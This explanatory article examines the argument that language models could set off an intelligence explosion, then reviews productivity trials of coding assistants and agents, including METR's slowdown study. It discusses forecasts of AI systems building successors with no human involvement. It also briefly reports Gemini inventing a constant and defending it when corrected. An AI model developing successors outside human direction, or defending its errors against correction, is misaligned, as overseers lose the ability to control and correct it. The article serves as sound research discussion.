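# Language Models and the Intelligence Explosion: The Argument and the Evidence from Coding Assistants

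## The argument that language models could set off an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. The idea dates from the 1960s. It became a practical question in the 2020s, when large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous amounts of it, began writing working code. AI companies build their models largely with code, and by 2026 the models were writing most of it. Some researchers and company leaders think this could compress years of AI progress into months. Others accept that the tools are useful but doubt that the process can sustain itself for long.

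### From Good's machine to language models

The classic form of the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that the machine could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Later quotations often drop this condition, but Vinge (1993) includes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century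 ended, which was wrong. He also guessed that the machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. That guess looks more accurate today, since language models are artificial neural networks.

The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". An explosion requires machines to keep designing better machines, with a large enough improvement each time. Suppose the first machine builds a successor that is 10% better, that one manages a further 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. The total gain never passes about 21%, even if the process continues for ever. The philosopher David Chalmers stated the assumption that rules this out, which is that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) records this as the "proportionality thesis". Tom Cunningham, an economist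 at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has since made the objection to Good explicit with eight co-authors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs into a bottleneck.

Good's argument starts with a machine that already surpasses every human intellectually, but the language-model version starts with a much less capable one. A trained model turns computing power into problem-solving output, so running more copies on more chips produces more code, proofs, designs and data analyses. That output speeds up work on software, science and new products. It speeds up the development of better models most of all, because so much of that work consists of writing code and running experiments on computers.

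Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent statement of the argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In the mechanism they describe, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. They estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Chan and colleagues also argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth of today's human researchers, so a large increase ought to matter too.

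Other technologies have contributed to their own improvement without explosive progress. Better chips, for instance, run better chip-design software. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ in how much of the work on each new generation the previous one does. As that share grows, each advance speeds up more of AI development.

Most of the debate concerns software alone. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops: AI can improve AI software, improve chip designs, or (with robots) build more chips. Training a new model takes about three months. Bringing new chip technology into production and making a useful number of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. A software intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms and training methods on a fixed stock of chips, would therefore come soonest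 and most suddenly. If the software loop is too weak to cause an explosion, the slower loops could still produce one later.

### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument from language models needs five premises:

1. Language models make single pieces of skilled work faster. A programmer fixes a given bug, or a consultant drafts a given memo, in less time with the model than without it.
2. The time saved becomes more finished software, science and products, instead of disappearing into checking, rework and code that nobody uses.
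3. The gain extends to AI research, which includes choosing experiments and interpreting them as well as writing the code that runs them.
4. Better models then speed up research by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of new ideas.
5. No other input, such as computing power or waiting time, halts the loop.

Researchers can test the first two by timing tasks, running randomised trials and examining company records. The third is harder to observe because a few firms hold the best evidence. In the standard growth model, the fourth depends on whether a single ratio, *r*, exceeds 1. The fifth depends partly on facts about research that nobody has yet measured well, such as how large an experiment has to be before its result carries over to a frontier model.

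Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow the loop. Diminishing returns could undermine the fourth premise. Limits on computing power and data, and slow processes such as long training runs, could undermine the fifth. Tasks that resist automation could undermine the third, and they can become a bottleneck again later even if the AI does everything else very quickly.

The premises also depend on one another less than their numbering suggests. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. The research loop needs only the narrow ones. AI research could in principle accelerate while hospitals, factories and law firms changed little, so disappointing economic statistics would not refute the third premise. A boom in commercial software would not establish it either. The second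 premise does contribute to the loop in one indirect way, because useful products bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips.

### From assistants to agents

The language models of 2022 and 2023 worked as coding assistants. GitHub Copilot suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. ChatGPT, and from March 2023 the stronger GPT-4, answered questions in a chat window. A person directed every step, describing the problem, copying the answer into an editor, running the program, pasting the error message back and asking again. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes the company's staff working this way with early chatbots, a short snippet at a time.

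A coding agent takes over that cycle. It receives a goal, reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error and tries again. It can work this way for minutes or hours without a person copying text back and forth. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. Before then, Claude models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic reports that they were writing more than 80% of it by May 2026. By then, agents were also delegating hours of work to other agents.

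METR measures this change by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR then put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. A model with a 12-hour horizon still fails half of the 12-hour tasks, and METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Even so, the horizon grew from seconds to more than a working day in four years.

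An experiment from 2023 usually measured a person using autocomplete or a chat window, so its result is weak evidence about an agent that works overnight. The shift to agents also affects the argument itself, because an assistant can produce only as much as its user has time to direct. Agents loosen that limit, so output can grow with the number of chips until people cannot check it fast enough. Anthropic has already found that human review became a new bottleneck as agents produced more code.

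### Three meanings of "faster"

A claim that AI makes research three times faster could refer to any of three quantities. The *task speed-up* is how much less time one defined piece of work takes with AI. The *labour speed-up* is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. The *progress speed-up* is how many times faster model capability is rising than in some earlier period.

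An invented example shows how far apart they can be. A researcher at an AI company works 40 hours a week, of which 20 go on writing code and 20 on choosing experiments, talking to colleagues and interpreting results. An agent makes the coding four times faster, a task speed-up of 4. The old week's work now takes 25 hours, so a full week holds 1.6 times as much of it. That is the labour speed-up. (If the coding took no time at all the figure would still only reach 2, because the other 20 hours remain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.)

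Suppose that half of the yearly improvement in the company's models comes from bigger training runs, which the agent does not affect, and half from better algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and the company has no more chips for experiments than before, so 1.6 times the labour might produce 1.3 times the discoveries. The models then improve about 1.15 times as fast. A fourfold gain, a 60% gain in labour and a 15% gain in the speed of model improvement are therefore all correct figures for the same tool.

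A company's models may also improve faster without any help from AI, for example if it doubles its stock of chips. In November 2026, AP (2026) reported, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That figure measures the progress speed-up but not how much of it was due to AI.

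Estimates of the human time saved can also mislead when people would otherwise have skipped the work. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the supervising engineer estimated that a human would have needed four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened otherwise. The company benefited, but it did not gain four years of an engineer's normal output, because it would never have spent four years on the job.

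Surveys can distinguish these quantities by asking about them separately. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes what AI companies should track, suggests asking staff how much faster AI tools make a particular task and, in a separate question, how much faster they expect AI progress to be over the next six months as a result.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

This feedback is usually called recursive self-improvement, a term that causes a lot of confusion. In a July 2026 note, Cunningham and his colleague Parker Whitfill sort its current uses (METR, 2026). Everyone uses it to mean that a model's capabilities feed back into making better models, but people disagree about how much feedback is needed for the term to apply.

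Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk count any feedback as recursive self-improvement. By their definition, it began years ago, when the first engineer at an AI company accepted a useful suggestion from a coding assistant. Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, in which capability doubles at shorter and shorter intervals instead of the regular intervals of exponential growth. Favaro and Clark require full autonomy, meaning that an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people, and they say nobody has reached it. Clark has also used the term more loosely. Cunningham quotes him distinguishing the fully autonomous, "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies compounds.

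Full autonomy and super-exponential growth can each occur without the other. A company might hand all its research to AI and find that each successor takes longer to build than the last, or progress might speed up year after year while people still choose the research directions. Cunningham and colleagues therefore drop the term and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress speeds up even when human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay constant. They roughly estimate that today's feedback is below the threshold for this but rising.

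*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, by contrast applies "recursive self-improvement" to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains fizzle out. This broad usage is more convenient because it leaves the strength of the feedback to be measured.

The term "intelligence explosion" has a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues use it for a mathematical event in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time, which probably no one in the field expects to happen literally. Chan and colleagues use it to mean years of advances arriving in months or less. Evidence against the first would not rule out the second.

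### Who makes the argument, and who doubts it

In the best-known forecast, made in May 2026, Clark put the chance at 60% or more that an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* also gives a figure of 30% by 2027. Clark argued that AI research mostly consists of scaling a system up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and scaling again, and that agents are already good at this kind of work. Ideas on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. Clark thought at the time that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, but argued that it might not need to.

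Clark's forecast is about autonomy, and he gives no odds that progress would then accelerate. He also helped to found Anthropic, which sells these models, though he says he reached his conclusion reluctantly. Anthropic's essay is more guarded. It describes three possible futures: the trend stalls, efficiency gains compound while humans keep setting the direction, or AI systems build their successors alone. Anthropic considers the first unlikely and thinks the evidence points towards the second.

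The companies are also trying to make this happen. OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and Anthropic publishes work on automated researchers for AI safety. Clark considers Google DeepMind the most cautious of the three.

Forecasters who were asked about speed gave lower odds. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a METR study of August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) gave 8%. Effective compute is training computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar question, whether six years of progress could fit into two. The forecasters' estimates for that question rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms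 human researchers on month-long projects. These answers predate the agents of 2026. Leaving aside regulation and conflict, Davidson and colleagues give about even odds that the software loop alone would keep accelerating after AI has completely taken over the research.

Skeptics dispute different premises of the argument. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, a Substack essay by akiranin responding to Clark, collects several of their objections. Arun Rao objects to the third premise, replying to Clark that automating pieces of AI research falls well short of running the whole process that produces a frontier model. Yann LeCun makes a more basic objection, that language models are a dead end however fast they code. Ege Erdil has argued that models still lack several basic abilities, including coherence over long periods. He once supported this by noting that models were producing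 no new insights in mathematics or science, but that is no longer true.

Seb Krier of Google DeepMind accepts that the loop may start, but expects energy supplies, the speed of robot manufacturing and the slowness of human institutions to hold it back. Of these, only energy supplies would directly affect a software intelligence explosion. Robots and institutions would mainly delay its effects on the rest of the world.

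## How much faster single tasks get: experiments with programmers and office professionals

Language models speed up many individual skilled tasks, as the first premise requires. The measured time savings range from undetectable to more than half, depending heavily on the worker and the task. The best evidence comes from randomised experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to two groups, give both groups the same task, and let only one group use AI. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be faster or keener than those who don't.

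### The Copilot experiment

The best-known result in this field is that programmers completed a task in 55.8% less time with GitHub Copilot. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) reported it in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. They hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork in May and June 2022, just before Copilot became generally available, and asked each to write a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Forty-five could use Copilot, while the other 50 could use anything else, including internet search. A programmer finished when their code first passed 12 automatic tests. Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it.

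This result means 55.8% less time, or about 2.3 times the speed, though people usually quote it as "55.8% faster". The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89% less time, or from 1.3 to 9 times the speed. So the experiment is good evidence that Copilot helped on this task, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft or GitHub, which sell the product.

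*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, calls this number the most-repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers. Most people who repeat it are talking about software development in general, but the experiment left out most of what software development involves.

The instructions asked for a "toy" server that never had to handle real network traffic. The full specification was about 20 lines long, and the programmers could see the tests their code had to pass. They started from a bare skeleton, with no existing codebase to read or avoid breaking. Nobody reviewed the result or had to maintain it, and Peng and colleagues did not examine its quality. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, so the programmers had good reason to stop as soon as the tests passed.

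Suppose the same code had been a feature in a real product and had needed another four hours of reading old code, testing and review, none of which Copilot made faster. The total would have fallen from 401 minutes to 311. The programmer would still have saved 90 minutes, but the saving would have been 22% instead of 55.8%. Peng and colleagues recognised that large collaborative projects might give different results. They also pointed out that Americans in computer and mathematical occupations earn about 2% of GDP, so a 55.8% gain across all of them would matter to the whole economy, but their experiment gives no reason to expect such a widespread gain.

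Google later ran an experiment that was closer to its engineers' normal work. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports that engineers with AI were about 21% faster. According to State of AI's *Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity*, 96 engineers did a complex C++ task, and the confidence interval was again wide. Researchers still chose the task, and *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that experiments of this kind cannot show whether developers get more done in their actual jobs.

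### The early stories about GPT-4

When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, social media filled with stories of people building a game or a website in an afternoon, and of programmers who felt ten times as productive. These stories are also evidence, though mainly of what the model could do rather than how much faster it made people. If someone with no training builds a working app, the model can supply the missing skill in at least one case. Experiments like the Copilot one would not have shown this, because they need a task that the group without AI can also finish.

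Individual stories can't show how much faster people work on average. We don't know how many failed attempts went unposted. Someone who did a job with AI can only guess how long it would have taken without it. Popular demonstrations, such as simple games, also tend to resemble thousands of programs in the training data, and people rarely report whether anyone was still using the program a month later.

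Many "ten times" claims mislead, even when the story behind them is accurate, because they apply the speed-up on a programmer's best task to the whole job. In a comment on Hacker News (2026), a programmer describes asking an AI model for a rate limiter, which is code that restricts how often users can call a service. The first version was poor and the second was fine. The task would have taken "a couple of hours or more" but took less than ten minutes. Taken at face value, that is a speed-up of at least 12 times. If a task like this comes up once a week, it saves about 110 minutes out of 40 hours, or less than 5%.

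Self-reports are an unreliable measure of speedup even when more people are asked. Peng and colleagues asked their Copilot users how much the tool had helped, and the average answer was 35%, well below the measured 55.8%. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, also gave an average of 35% when asked how much it would have helped them. The users may have been reporting what they expected of such a tool. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, surveyed 57 employees of a technology company, of whom 44 reported a productivity gain of at least 25%. That gain is plausible, but the survey is mainly evidence that the employees liked the tools.

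### Writing, consulting and customer support

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang tested ChatGPT on office writing. Their online experiment in early 2023 included 453 college-educated professionals, such as marketers, managers and data analysts. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Half of them could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for the second task. On that task, this group took 11 minutes less than the control group's average of 27, or 40% less time. Evaluators who did not know which texts involved ChatGPT also graded the group's work 0.45 standard deviations higher. Differences this large would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.001).

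The professionals added little to ChatGPT's output. A third of those with access to it reported submitting its first answer unedited. Those who did edit stayed active for only about three minutes after pasting in the text, and longer editing did not bring higher grades. On average, the work of the group with access scored no better than raw ChatGPT output. The professionals could contribute so little because the tasks called for clear, generic prose and required no fact-checking or knowledge of a particular company. Noy and Zhang expected smaller savings in real jobs for this reason. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who were not using ChatGPT at work said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

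In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) had 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group take part in a test of GPT-4 on tasks that suited it and on one that did not. The "jagged frontier" is the boundary between what a model does well and badly, which does not match human ideas of easy and hard. One set of tasks involved inventing a product and planning its launch. According to Empirical Economics of AI, a collection of research summaries, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of these tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of more than 40% higher quality.

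The other task was a business case that the researchers had designed to be too difficult for GPT-4. Consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with evidence from interviews. According to Business Data Solutions' summary of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), 84.5% of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4, one of which had also received an introduction to writing prompts. Consultants with GPT-4 could have ignored it and done as well as their colleagues, but they could not easily tell that the task was beyond its abilities. MIT Sloan identifies this problem as a lesson for managers.

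A case built around the weaknesses of a 2023 model is a poor guide to what a 2026 model gets wrong. The experiment still shows why measuring speed alone is not enough, because getting a wrong answer sooner is not a productivity gain.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 customer support agents for months as they did their ordinary jobs. The agents, mostly in the Philippines, answered technical questions for a company selling business software. A tool built on GPT-3 suggested replies during each chat, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet. Agents with the tool resolved 0.30 more problems per hour, a gain of 15% on a base of 1.97. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 12% to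 19%.

Managers decided who got the tool first, so the experiment was not fully randomised. If they favoured stronger agents, the estimate could be too high. The researchers checked this by using the date on which each agent's team first got access, instead of the agent's own date, and found a larger gain. The 15% estimate is therefore fairly reliable. It is much more precise than the Copilot result and also much smaller, even though the AI company had trained the tool for exactly this work. The average chat became only 8.5% shorter, and the rest of the gain came largely from agents handling more chats at once.

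### Learning an unfamiliar library

Most of these people were doing work they already knew, but *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied programmers who had to learn a new library. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship. They recruited 52 people who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request.

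The AI assistant did not make participants significantly faster (p = 0.39). Engineer's Codex reports median times of about 19.5 minutes with AI and 23 without. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 on a quiz taken afterwards without AI (p = 0.01). The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because the control group had made more errors and had to fix them on their own.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to find out why a tool able to write the whole answer saved so little time. Only 16 of the 25 people they could observe in the AI group ever asked for code. Many asked for explanations instead, and some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The four who delegated everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Four who kept asking the assistant to find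 their mistakes were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and had the lowest score, 24%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the differences are suggestive at best.

The paper doesn't show that AI makes people slower, though Goedecke complained in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that readers quickly took it as proof of this. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. If the researchers counted those four as taking 35 minutes, the comparison understates the benefit of AI.

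An earlier pilot with 20 people had found a significant speed-up with AI (p = 0.03), and 90% of the AI group finished both tasks, against 60% of the control group. In the recordings, people without AI lost time on Python details unrelated to Trio, such as how to format text. Shen and Tamkin added hints about these details to the main experiment, which found no significant speed-up. With samples this small, the difference could be chance. But a few lines of instructions might also have saved much of the time that the assistant saved in the pilot.

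### Trials of coding agents

The tools discussed so far were assistants, and randomised evidence on coding agents is more limited. RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* describes an experiment by Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI, the company behind the agent OpenHands. Twenty experienced Copilot users, all new to agents, tried realistic tasks with both tools in random order. They completed 60% of the tasks correctly with OpenHands and 25% with Copilot (p = 0.02). When they succeeded, the agent roughly halved their active working time. Some tasks that involved collecting data from websites were finished only with the agent, so no speed-up can be calculated for them.

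*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, July 2026) reports a larger trial, in which 54 computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. One group had an agent that edited their files directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so those students had to write most of the code. The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the 15 requirements.

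Balepur and colleagues then took the agent away and asked everyone to add features to their own program. The agent group's advantage largely disappeared. That group also scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about how their code worked (p < 0.002). The agent had given them better code to start from, but they understood it less well, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Speeding up a task can therefore leave more work for whoever next has to change the program.

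Both trials compared an agent with weaker AI rather than with no AI. Even a restricted chatbot gives some help, so the gain over unaided work was probably larger than the gain these trials measured. A no-AI group has become hard to arrange. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4.1, which was more than a year old by the time their paper appeared. Trials take months to run and publish, so the agents they test are usually well behind the ones people are using.

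### Who gains most, and on what

Averages across many studies are lower than the famous results. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, Coupé and Wu (2025) combined the early research and estimated an average gain of 17%. They also found some evidence that gains are larger in experiments than in other kinds of study. That average combines very different measures. In research on coding assistants alone, Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 separate measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study used five. The differences between people and tasks are more informative than the average.

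Less skilled workers usually gain most. In the customer support data, the weakest fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems per hour with AI, while the strongest fifth showed no significant change and their customers became slightly less satisfied. Among the consultants, the bottom half improved by 43% and the top half by 17%. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that junior programmers also gained more in field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Peng and colleagues saw signs of the same pattern, but with only 70 finishers the result fell just short of statistical significance.

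The customer support tool suggests one reason. Its makers had trained it to give extra weight to conversations by the best agents, so it passed their methods on to everyone else. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. The best agents mostly got their own advice back, though they followed the suggestions at about the same rate as other agents. By contrast, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that at Alibaba the weakest fifth of customer service agents followed 39% of the AI's suggestions and the strongest fifth only 18%.

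Noy and Zhang's experiment shows another mechanism. If people hand in whatever the model writes, their work ends up at the model's level, which is a big improvement for weak writers but no improvement for strong ones. People with low grades on the first task gained one or two points on a seven-point scale when they got ChatGPT, while people with high grades scored the same as before. Both groups saved about ten minutes.

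Shen and Tamkin cite an exception to this pattern, a study in which GPT-4 gave business advice to small-business owners in Kenya. The more successful owners improved their results, while the less successful ones did worse. Skill may matter more when the model gives advice than when it writes a press release, because the user has to judge whether the advice suits the business before carrying it out.

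The type of task also matters because it affects how long it takes to describe the job to the AI and check the result, and how often the work has to be redone. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand. If describing it takes five minutes, checking takes five, and the AI fails one time in ten, the average time is 16 minutes, including the hour of manual work after each failure. If the same job is part of a large, old program, explaining the context might take 15 minutes and checking 20, and the AI might fail half the time. The average is then 65 minutes, five more than doing the job by hand.

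The Copilot server was almost an ideal case of the first kind, since it came with a short specification and automatic tests. The writing tasks also had short specifications, and nobody had to check any facts. Better models fail less often, and agents that can read a whole codebase need less explanation, so more jobs should become the first kind over time. The time spent checking may be the slowest to fall, especially if users understand the code less well than they used to.

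AI researchers matter most to the intelligence explosion argument. They are experts, they often know their own code well, and much of their work is hard to specify, so the early experiments suggest that they gained less from coding assistants than the average participant did. Experts gain little in quality from a model that is worse than they are, but they could gain a lot if models surpass them. In Balepur and colleagues' trial, stronger students wrote better programs with the chatbot, but with the agent everyone did well regardless of prior skill.

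Very few experiments have tested experts on code they know. In the best-known one, which METR ran in 2025, developers took 19% longer with AI, according to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026).

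## The trial that found a slowdown, and why developers misjudge their own speed

METR's 2025 trial is the best evidence on how early-2025 AI affected expert programmers working on code they already knew. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. For the intelligence explosion argument, the mistaken belief matters more than the slowdown, because the models have improved since then but many claims about faster AI research still rest on researchers' estimates of their own speed.

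### How the trial worked

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. Between February and June 2025 they completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

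On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat window and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could search the web but not use generative AI. Another contributor usually reviewed the finished work, and the recorded time included fixing any problems the reviewer raised. Review was a much stricter standard than the automatic tests in the Copilot experiment.

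Because METR randomised tasks instead of people, each developer served as their own comparison. The tasks still varied in length from minutes to hours, so the researchers used each developer's forecast of the time needed without AI to adjust for difficulty:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and the percentage change in time is e^β − 1. The estimate of β was about 0.17, which gives the 19%. Without the adjustment, the AI tasks took 34% longer, partly because the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted estimate runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the true effect could have been almost nothing or a serious slowdown, but a large speed-up is very unlikely.

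Most forecasters had expected a speedup. Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted average time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

### Why AI slowed them down

Developers were free to ignore the AI, so anyone who judged it accurately was unlikely to lose much time to it. Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors and think five probably contributed to the slowdown, including developers' over-optimism about the AI.

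The other four concern the fit between the tools and the work. Developers knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add, and AI slowed them most on the kinds of task they had done before. The projects were large and complex. Much of the knowledge needed to change them, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because old files depended on it, existed only in people's heads. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and every developer reported having to change its code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the results and solving it by hand.

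Domenic Denicola, a participant who maintains jsdom, a million-line imitation of a web browser, reported that the agent ignored the project's conventions even though neighbouring folders were full of examples. Gemini also added a constant that the web standard did not contain, and defended it when corrected. Such mistakes would hardly matter in a throwaway program, but in jsdom someone had to catch and correct each one.

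Screen recordings similarly show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle somewhat more often.

These explanations are tentative, because splitting 246 tasks into subgroups leaves few in each. Becker and colleagues could not tell whether ten other factors contributed to the slowdown, and they found evidence against six more, including cheating by developers and the use of outdated models.

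### The main criticisms

Sixteen developers is a small sample. Twelve of them were slower with AI, so the result does not depend on one or two people, but another 16 maintainers might have had different results. The developers also timed themselves. Becker and colleagues checked these times against the length of the screen recordings. For the same tasks, the recordings showed a slowdown of 25% and the developers' own times showed 24%.

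Recht (2025) argues that the statistical analysis wrongly assumes that the time one task takes does not depend on which other tasks were assigned AI. For example, developers chose the order of their tasks after the coin flips, so they could have saved the no-AI tasks for when they felt fresh. That would have made AI look slower than it was. No developer reported doing this, but the researchers could not rule it out.

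AI might also have led developers to do more than each task required. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use it, though this could easily be chance (p = 0.16). But developers who noticed their tasks growing were slowed less than the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained the slowdown.

The most discussed criticism of the trial is that its developers lacked experience with the tool. More than half had never used Cursor, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) suggested that the slowdown mainly reflected a steep learning curve. Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, replied that earlier experiments had found speed-ups among people with similar or less experience of their tools. More than 90% of METR's developers had also used language models before. According to a commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog who had advised METR on the statistics,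 METR told the outside experts that only 25% of the developers had used Cursor. The true figure was 44%, so the experts predicted a large time saving even though they underestimated the developers' experience.

The trial shows little sign of a learning curve. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made no meaningful difference. The best evidence for one was a single developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who was faster with AI. But a second developer, who had been slower with AI, later told METR that they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. *Reading the METR Productivity Study* (2026) reports that including both moved the estimate for experienced users from a speed-up of about 25% to roughly zero, though two people are too few to settle the question. Rush also noted that heavy users may get worse at working without AI, which would make the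 tools look better than they are.

Developers did most of the tasks with early models, in February and March 2025, when Claude Code had only just appeared. Becker and colleagues said from the start that later models might speed up the same people on the same projects. The 19% slowdown is therefore good evidence about early 2025 but very weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

### Why the tools felt faster than they were

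On average, a task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes when AI was available, but the developers believed afterward that it had taken 48. In a note on how it presented the trial, METR (2025) says it considered leading with this gap between actual and believed time instead of the slowdown. The confidence interval for the slowdown comes close to zero but is far from the 20% saving the developers believed in, and METR thought the gap was more likely to hold in other settings.

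One possible reason is that people mistake ease for speed. Some participants found working with AI less tiring, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Denicola enjoyed turning repetitive work into a game of getting the agent to do everything, but did not think it was quicker. Occasional spectacular successes may also keep people trying for too long. Quentin Anthony, the developer who was faster with AI, compared language models to a "big dopamine shortcut button" that might solve the whole problem at once, in comments reported in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*

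Like the Copilot users in the experiment by Peng and colleagues, the developers may have reported what they already believed about the tool. Their estimates of the time saved changed little, from 24% before the trial to 20% after it. But the Copilot users underestimated their time saving, so developers do not always err in the same direction.

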